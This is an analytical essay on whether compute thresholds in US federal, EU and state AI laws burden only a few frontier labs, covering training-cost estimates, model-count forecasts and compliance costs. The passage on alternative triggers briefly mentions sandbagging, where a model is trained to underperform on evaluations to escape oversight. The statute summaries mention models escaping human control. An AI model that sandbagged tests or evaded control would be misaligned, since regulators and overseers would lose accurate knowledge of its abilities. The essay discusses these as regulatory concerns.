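# The argument that compute thresholds burden only a few frontier AI labs

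## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The amount is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which the developer can estimate before training begins. Since 2023, the United States government, the European Union and three American states have adopted rules with compute thresholds. Each threshold is either 10^25 or 10^26 operations (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros).

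The rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, and mostly address the harms that lawmakers fear from the strongest of them, such as help with building a biological weapon. Most AI companies never train a model near the thresholds. Researchers who defend the thresholds, chiefly at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, base much of their case on this. They argue that large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold places duties on a few rich firms and leaves start-ups and universities alone. How far that is true depends first on what the threshold measures and what each law requires of the firms above it.

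### Counting operations

A model consists of many numeric values called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step, using multiplications and additions. Most of these are floating-point operations, or FLOPs, meaning arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a GovAI paper (Heim and Koessler, 2024), defines training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model. The American rules count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not get below the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

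FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 chips running for a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time than this because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data, but newer chips are several times faster.

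For language models there is a standard estimate that needs no knowledge of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter is used in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only the active ones.

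Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both its parameter count (405 billion) and the size of its training data (about 15.6 trillion tokens).

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The model therefore falls under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but would trigger none of the American rules. The American threshold is ten times the European one, but Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about twenty months.

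Developers first train a model on broad data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training), for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Whether a threshold should count both stages is open to dispute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, and they thought it impractical to remeasure compute after every adjustment to a model. By contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data, and the three state laws add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the choice probably matters more now than it did in 2024.

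### The federal order and the EU AI Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first of these rules to take effect. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to notify the federal government. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief would need to run a copy) and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. A separate reporting duty covered large computing clusters, which the order measured in operations per second. None of these duties depended on a company's revenue. No model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a critical commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy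 think tank. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025, but all three states have kept the 10^26 threshold.

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its line is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and works as a presumption: a general-purpose model above it counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, shows otherwise. Heim and Koessler list what follows for the provider. It must

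- notify the European Commission,
- evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks it poses,
- report serious incidents,
- secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

None of these duties depends on revenue. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, so an ageing or inefficient model might be exempted. The state laws have no such exception and treat all models above 10^26 the same, whatever their capability. The Commission can also change the European threshold by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve.

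### Three state laws with two tests

The next law was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted close copies, so most of what is true of SB 53 is also true of their laws.

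Each law applies one test for training compute and one for revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Some duties apply to all frontier developers, but the heavier ones apply only to large frontier developers.

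| Duty | Who carries it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new model | All above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of critical safety incidents | All above 10^26 | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers | All above 10^26 | Yes | No such rule | Yes |
| Published safety framework | Only above $500 million | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
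| Ownership disclosure and fees | Only above $500 million | No | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Only above $500 million | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Civil penalty, at most | Only above $500 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The duties that depend on compute alone are fairly light. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, shows that the basic transparency report need only include a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes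 death or injury, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The framework must cover much more. In it, a large developer describes how it tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The developer must follow its own framework, review it every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. It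 must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. In California, it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

In all three states, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, meaning those above the revenue floor. In California, a small company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report, but the attorney general could not fine it under the act for failing to. Its main legal risk would come from the whistleblower rules, which let an employee who suffers retaliation sue any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

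Companies that build on other people's models seem to be outside the laws. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model has not itself used 10^26 operations. Read without that definition, the rule that adds fine-tuning to the original training run could cover a start-up that made a small change to someone else's huge model.

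The revenue floor includes gross revenue from any business, so a lab that belongs to a large corporate group counts as large from its first day. The floor is based on the previous year's revenue and excludes money from investors, so a lab with billions in funding and few customers could train a frontier model and have only the light duties until its previous year's revenue passed the floor.

In its findings, California's legislature referred to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could require further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but changing the compute threshold would take a new law.

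### Where the states differ

New York's version changed the most. The first text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a $100 million minimum for the cost of training compute and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. An audit requirement was also dropped from the bill after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

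The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that names its main owners. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI. A new office in the state's financial regulator may add reporting requirements by regulation, so the burden on developers could grow without another legislative vote.

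Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference from the other two states' laws, which don't require one. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, and requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

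As of December 2026, only California's law is in force, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, endorses their general approach. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

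The template may change. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and "kill switches", according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. In Congress, a bipartisan House discussion draft uses the states' 10^26 definition. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of compute and applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model.

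Defenders of compute thresholds argue that setting them this high lets regulators monitor the most capable models without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. Critics reply that the duties cost too much for models that pose no catastrophic risk, or that the thresholds cover the wrong models.

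## The argument premise by premise

Defenders of compute thresholds rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their papers, it has four premises:

1. Training costs rise with training compute. Heim and Koessler treat the two as proportional, so a run ten times as large costs about ten times as much.
2. Only well-funded developers can pay for a run above a high threshold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make this claim about 10^26 FLOP.
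3. Crossing the threshold triggers notification, testing and risk assessment, while restrictions on the model depend on what the tests find. Heim and Koessler call a threshold with this role an "initial filter".
4. Other triggers would reach more firms or come too late to prevent harm. The bluntest version of this claim is in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from an online publication about AI.

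If all four premises hold, the burden of regulation stays on a few developers that can bear it. The argument concerns only that burden. A law could spare every small company and still cover the wrong models, so defenders of compute thresholds must also show that compute tracks risk at least roughly.

### What a training run costs

Sastry and colleagues present narrow coverage as a safeguard against government overreach. They survey many ways to govern AI through computing hardware, some of them intrusive, and they worry about privacy and the concentration of power. The first of their five guardrails is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules aimed at those chips would therefore leave almost all computing unaffected.

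Sastry and colleagues give the example of a part of Biden's executive order on cloud companies, which called for identity checks on foreign customers who bought enough compute to train a model with 10^26 operations. They write that "no individual consumer, or even university lab or start-up" would operate at that level, and put the price at no less than $100 million.

That price is much too low on their own assumptions. In the footnote behind it, they calculate the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the amount in question. They assume Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, 30% utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved in practice) and a rental price of $5.60 per chip per hour.

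useful speed = 990 × 10^12 × 0.30 ≈ 2.97 × 10^14 FLOP per second

chip-hours = (2 × 10^25) ÷ (2.97 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 18.7 million

cost = 18.7 million × $5.60 ≈ $105 million

The same inputs give about $520 million for 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, and about $52 million for 10^25, the European threshold, so the slip understates their case.

Heim and Koessler give much lower estimates of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they call "rather optimistic". This lower price explains only part of the gap, because at 30% utilisation 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $170 million. To reach $70 million, each chip would have to do about 2.4 times as much useful work per hour as in the earlier calculation, so $70 million looks like a low estimate for 2024.

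Both sums cover only the chips for the final large training run, so the full cost, including staff and earlier experiments, is higher. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

The claim that only rich developers can cross the threshold is therefore much stronger at 10^26 than at 10^25. Even $70 million is more than a university lab could plausibly spend on one training run, and more than most start-ups ever raise. At 10^25, the claim depends on which cost estimate is closer. Most start-ups couldn't pay $52 million, but a venture-funded company could pay $7 million.

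The European threshold covered start-ups early on. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) listed the systems then above it as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Inflection 2, the last of which came from a start-up. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

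Heim and colleagues also report that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had entered "compute partnerships" with large American technology companies. Even Mistral, which had presented itself as a European champion, had done so. A start-up with such a partner can train above the threshold before it earns much money, and the legal duties then fall on the start-up as the developer. The premise therefore identifies companies with access to capital, which are usually but not always large.

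Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, makes a bolder version of the claim in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He describes a possible training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. He argues that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise that much, and that regulating frontier training therefore means regulating the technology giants and their partners.

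This argument, though, is about the largest training run of the day, which is getting more expensive. A run with a fixed number of operations gets cheaper as chips improve, so Belfield's conclusion follows only if the threshold rises with the frontier, which he says is the intention. In California, raising the threshold would require a new law.

### The threshold as a first filter

How much it matters who crosses the line depends on what happens to them next. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as an initial filter, a cheap first test that selects models for closer examination without deciding what their developers must finally do. They derive this role from five questions that they think policymakers must answer together:

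1. Which risks should the law counter? (For example, large-scale harm to society.)
2. Which models could pose those risks? (Advanced general-purpose models.)
3. Which measurable quantity do those models have in common? (Training compute.)
4. At what value of that quantity do the risks begin? (10^26 operations, say.)
5. What should the law require of models above that value? (Reporting, evaluation and risk assessment.)

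If a law's threshold uses a quantity that is easy to measure, companies can tell in advance whether the law covers them, but such quantities tend to be crude indicators of danger. Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder metrics should trigger cheaper and less final duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

Under this rule, a large training run is enough reason to require a company to notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks, but the safeguards it must keep in place should depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler allow a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also think compute alone can justify firmer requirements if the threshold is so high that only a handful of rich companies cross it.

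They point out that regulators already use simple numbers in this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a fuller ecological risk assessment. These comparisons support the two-step procedure better than they support the choice of compute as the number. More users means more people exposed to a platform's faults, and a contaminant's concentration directly measures the hazard, whereas training compute is further removed from any harm.

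The laws follow this design to different degrees. Biden's order came closest, since it mostly required companies to report. The EU AI Act also requires developers to mitigate risks and secure their models, which Heim and Koessler admit may appear to go beyond an initial filter. They want the EU's codes of practice to tie specific safeguards to test results, and they approve of the provision that lets a developer show that its model poses no systemic risk.

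The state laws fit the premise less well because they have no such exit. A large developer's framework does tie its precautions to test results, as the premise says. But the developer has to pay for the framework, and in Illinois for the audit, even if its tests find nothing dangerous. It therefore incurs much of the cost once it crosses the compute threshold and the revenue floor, before anyone has evidence that the model is risky.

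### Other possible triggers

Heim and Koessler rate eleven possible metrics on six features that a regulator would want. The table gives their ratings for training compute and the three most relevant alternatives. Capability evaluations include red-teaming and benchmarks, which are standardised tests. Effective compute is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older algorithms.

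| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Effective compute | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Hard to circumvent | High | Low to medium | Medium | High |
| Known early | Before training | Before release, but not before training | Before release, but not before training | Sometimes before release |
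| Externally verifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Tracks cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium |

Heim and Koessler call these ratings a "first-pass ranking", based on judgement rather than measurement. Training compute rates well on the practical features but only moderately on tracking risk, which they consider the most important of the six. These ratings support using training compute as a first filter, but for little else.

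The clearest advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute in advance and tighten security before the training run begins. An evaluation needs a trained model, and by then a thief may have had months to steal it. User numbers are a fair guide to the risk of accidents, but they are available only after release and miss anything that goes wrong before then.

Evaluations are also easier to manipulate than training compute. A company can choose tests that suit it, or train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an honest tester has trouble proving that a model lacks some ability, since small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay under a threshold, however, gets a weaker model unless it also improves its methods.

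Effective compute would keep thresholds from becoming obsolete as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler find it promising and think it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. But they advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance to use or at what point in a model's life to take it.

Training compute is also hard to measure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that without a standard method, it is unclear which activities a developer should count. Heim and Koessler argue that the details hardly matter when training runs grow fourfold every year. This is a good answer for a model far above the threshold, but it is less helpful to a company just below it, and smaller companies are the most likely to be in that position.

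Lawmakers have also tried adding a cost condition. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A cost condition keeps smaller developers exempt as compute gets cheaper, but it also removes some of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million, the bill would not have covered a training run of the size it was meant to regulate.

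### Would testing every model hurt start-ups more?

Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks" instead. Transformer replied that this alternative would be worse for the companies it was supposed to help, because without a threshold every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model. It called this "a death knell for many startups" and predicted thousands of evaluations of models that could be expected to pose no risk.

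Under its own proposal, the state would set a threshold above GPT-4's compute but below that of the next generation, and have developers test every model over it for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Restrictions would then depend on the results. If the tests found no such abilities, the threshold would rise again, so that only "a handful of the largest AI developers" ever had to comply.

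The essay is probably right about full evaluations. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and sensitive information, and it isn't much cheaper for a small developer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise warns that red-teaming and audits could constrain small organisations and academics. But neither work estimates what an evaluation would cost, so any estimate of how many start-ups would fail is a guess.

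The bigger weakness is that Transformer compares only two options, a compute threshold and full testing for everyone. A regulator could instead require a cheap, automated benchmark for models well below the threshold and order a full evaluation only for those with high scores. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is a loose precedent. This proposal would have required registration and benchmarks for lower-compute models, and a safety plan and permit for larger ones.

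In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues suggest another version of the idea, in which regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They intend this to catch developers who understate their training compute, but it would also pick out a surprisingly capable small model whose compute was reported honestly.

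Heim and Koessler's objections to evaluations also apply to cheap ones, though not all equally. They warn that easy tests are easy to game. This worry seems overstated for general benchmarks, because developers want high scores to attract customers. It is more serious for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score would spare the developer further regulation. But general benchmarks may reveal little about whether a model can help with a weapon, and no benchmark can show, before a training run starts, whether the developer needs to secure it.

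A cheap test therefore couldn't replace the compute threshold, but could work alongside it. The test would place a small duty on many more companies and might catch dangerous models below the threshold. The case against full testing for everyone doesn't rule this out.

### Who makes the argument

A small group of researchers wrote most of these papers. Lennart Heim, then at GovAI, co-wrote four of the works discussed here, and Belfield co-wrote two of those four as well as writing his own paper. This overlap makes the papers' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent papers. The 2024 paper on computing power also had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that a high threshold covers.

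Even within this circle, researchers differ on where to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler considered the European threshold of 10^25 reasonable in 2024 because it covered the models then at the frontier. A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. They thought that thresholds work best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that the existing one would capture too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They were mainly concerned with how many models a regulator can evaluate properly, and less with companies' compliance costs.

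According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advocates of regulating models argue that this approach concentrates compliance on developers and leaves everyone else free to use AI as they see fit. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the era of ever-larger pre-training runs made light rules for well-resourced companies possible, and considers how to keep that advantage if the era ends.

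Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), writing for the research organisation RAND in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, note that only a limited number of companies meet the EU's threshold, but they do not use this to argue for the threshold. They conclude that American firms, which make up much of that group, have an opportunity to help write the EU's codes of practice.

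Belfield draws the most demanding conclusions from the same premise, that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. He sketches a path towards government approval before training, inspections of data centres and official permission to release high-risk models. Companies that refused oversight could lose access to advanced chips. Approval before training would restrict a developer before there was any model to test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute is only a first filter. Belfield thinks the companies could cope because compliance would be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development", but he offers no estimate to support this.

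## How many companies are covered and what it costs them

The argument for compute thresholds depends on few companies crossing them and on those companies being able to afford the duties. Most published figures on coverage are counts of models. These counts overstate the number of developers, because a leading lab releases several large models a year, but they leave out companies that only modify or build on someone else's model.

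### Models and developers above 10^25

By mid-2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It searched recent releases from the leading labs, the top of the benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It didn't count fine-tuned versions of a model separately.

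Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch had to estimate much of it. It calculated the total directly when it knew enough about the training run. For many other language models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. To do this, it used models whose compute was known to fit a curve relating score to compute on each benchmark.

Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the European threshold of 10^25, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It also found 22 more models that it believed were under 10^25 but couldn't rule out.

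Twelve organisations developed the 33 models. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

Three companies account for 19 of the models on this list, so "a few frontier labs" describes the top of it well. The phrase fits the rest less well, because Aramco is an oil company, and Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu were start-ups with far less money than OpenAI. But the list includes no university, and a threshold only 20% higher would have excluded Aramco, Huawei and Inflection, whose models are all at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25.

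The description fitted the American threshold much better. Epoch put only one model clearly above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. It also listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but called that figure speculative. It gave no figure for several of the newest OpenAI and Google models, so more models may have been above the threshold.

Some of the 12 organisations may have no duties under the EU AI Act, because it doesn't apply to models available only outside the Union. That may exclude some of the Chinese models.

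### Two forecasts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a GovAI paper, forecasts how many models will cross each threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning start from all the computing power used for AI and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from another researcher's forecast, and 6.3, from the historical record, with weights they admit are subjective. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divide that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

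They ran this simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median, with the range that contained 90% of the runs in brackets.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

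The bottom row counts models released in a single year, while the other rows are running totals, so they can't be compared directly. The medians imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, compared with 15 near the frontier. That difference is still large, but smaller than the roughly tenfold gap between 15 and the running total of 165.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from spending on the computing cluster, the price-performance of the chips and the length of the run. It then estimates how many other models developers will train each year and how much less compute they will use than the largest. If past trends continue, about 30 models will have used more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030.

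Epoch also projected two less likely scenarios. If investment levels off and only one or two developers stay at the frontier, the 2030 figure is 61. If investors put $1 trillion into a single cluster and many more companies compete, it is 528. The figures for the start of 2027 are about 10 and 80.

The two central forecasts for the end of 2026 are 24 and about 30. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data, because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. That database leaves out models that few people use or cite, so both forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially once a threshold is far behind the frontier.

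So far the forecasts have held up reasonably well, though the tests are weak. Kumar and Manning's simulation reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they fitted it to data from those years. It gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch had found 24. Epoch's count of 33 in mid-2025 was already within the forecast range for the end of that year, and Bertuzzi's later expectation of tens of models also fits. The leading models now reportedly take about 10^27 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the first two models will pass that mark by the end of 2026.

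Neither forecast gives the number of companies. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their 2025 share of models, they would develop more than half of the 165 models. The number of regulated firms would then grow much more slowly than the number of models, but it would probably still be several times larger than the "few" in the argument.

### Why a fixed threshold covers more firms each year

Two trends widen the coverage of a fixed threshold. One is spending. Epoch found that investment in the largest training cluster had roughly tripled each year, and companies behind the leaders are spending more too, so more of them can pay for a run of any given size. The other is price-performance. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, which adds up to a factor of ten in seven years:

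2^(7 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 10

If the cost of compute keeps falling about tenfold every seven years, a run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $520 million in 2024 would cost about $52 million in 2031, the same as a run at the European threshold cost in 2024. A run at the European threshold would then cost about $5 million, which many start-ups could afford.

Epoch AI concludes from its forecast that regulators will have to raise a threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. Based on their own forecast, Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either narrow the rules' scope or lighten the duties for less risky models while hiring more staff to supervise them.

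They also examine relative thresholds, which move with the largest training run to date. Every three months, for example, a regulator could look up the largest existing model and apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. This keeps the yearly number of covered models roughly constant, as the bottom row of the table shows. With the largest runs at about 10^27, the relative threshold would now be about 10^26. The state laws currently use the same number, but theirs is fixed and will not rise as training runs grow.

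A relative threshold would also give developers some certainty. The largest run to date can only grow, so the threshold can only rise, and a company that starts a run below it can't become covered halfway through. The difficulty is for the regulator, which would have to know how much compute the largest model took. Epoch had to guess this for many of the models on its list. Kumar and Manning also raise a question of principle but leave it open. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, it stays just as dangerous after a rival trains a larger one.

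### What compliance might cost

People who argue about the burden rarely estimate its cost. Kumar and Manning warn of "excessive regulatory burdens" and Belfield expects the burdens to be small, but none of them gives a figure.

As a rough calculation, suppose that compliance takes ten full-time specialists at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year. That is about 0.6% of the $520 million price of a run at 10^26 FLOP, and 0.6% of the $500 million revenue floor in the state laws. Even if audits and extra security made the bill ten times larger, it would come to about 6%. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, $3 million is about 6% of the cost of a run on the higher 2024 estimate of $52 million, and over 40% on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million. The staffing figure is only an assumption, but any fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of the price of a smaller run. An expense that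 hardly matters at 10^26 could therefore be serious for a small company at 10^25, and its share will grow as training gets cheaper.

The best argument against the thresholds is that they favour the largest labs over newcomers, even though the same rules apply to both. Most of the duties are a fixed cost for each company, which has to write a safety framework, run a security programme and hire an auditor however many models or customers it has. The largest labs already do much of this work, so the law adds little to their costs, while a newcomer has to build everything from scratch.

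The duties could also reach companies that never trained a large model. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules might apply to firms that modify a covered model, perhaps even by adding software around it, and that their forecast leaves such firms out. The European Commission's guidelines have since reduced this risk. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Adding software around a model uses no training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

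The law may still affect companies that only build products on a covered model, for instance if the model's developer delays a release or passes on the costs of complying. These companies are probably the largest group, but the effect on each is likely to be small.

### The dispute over Anthropic's proposal

In 2026 the argument about small companies became a public quarrel between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

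The duties would be heavier than California's. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework, regularly hire an independent evaluator, and test its defences against intruders.

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by August Sacks was repeating his charge of "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tried to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending.

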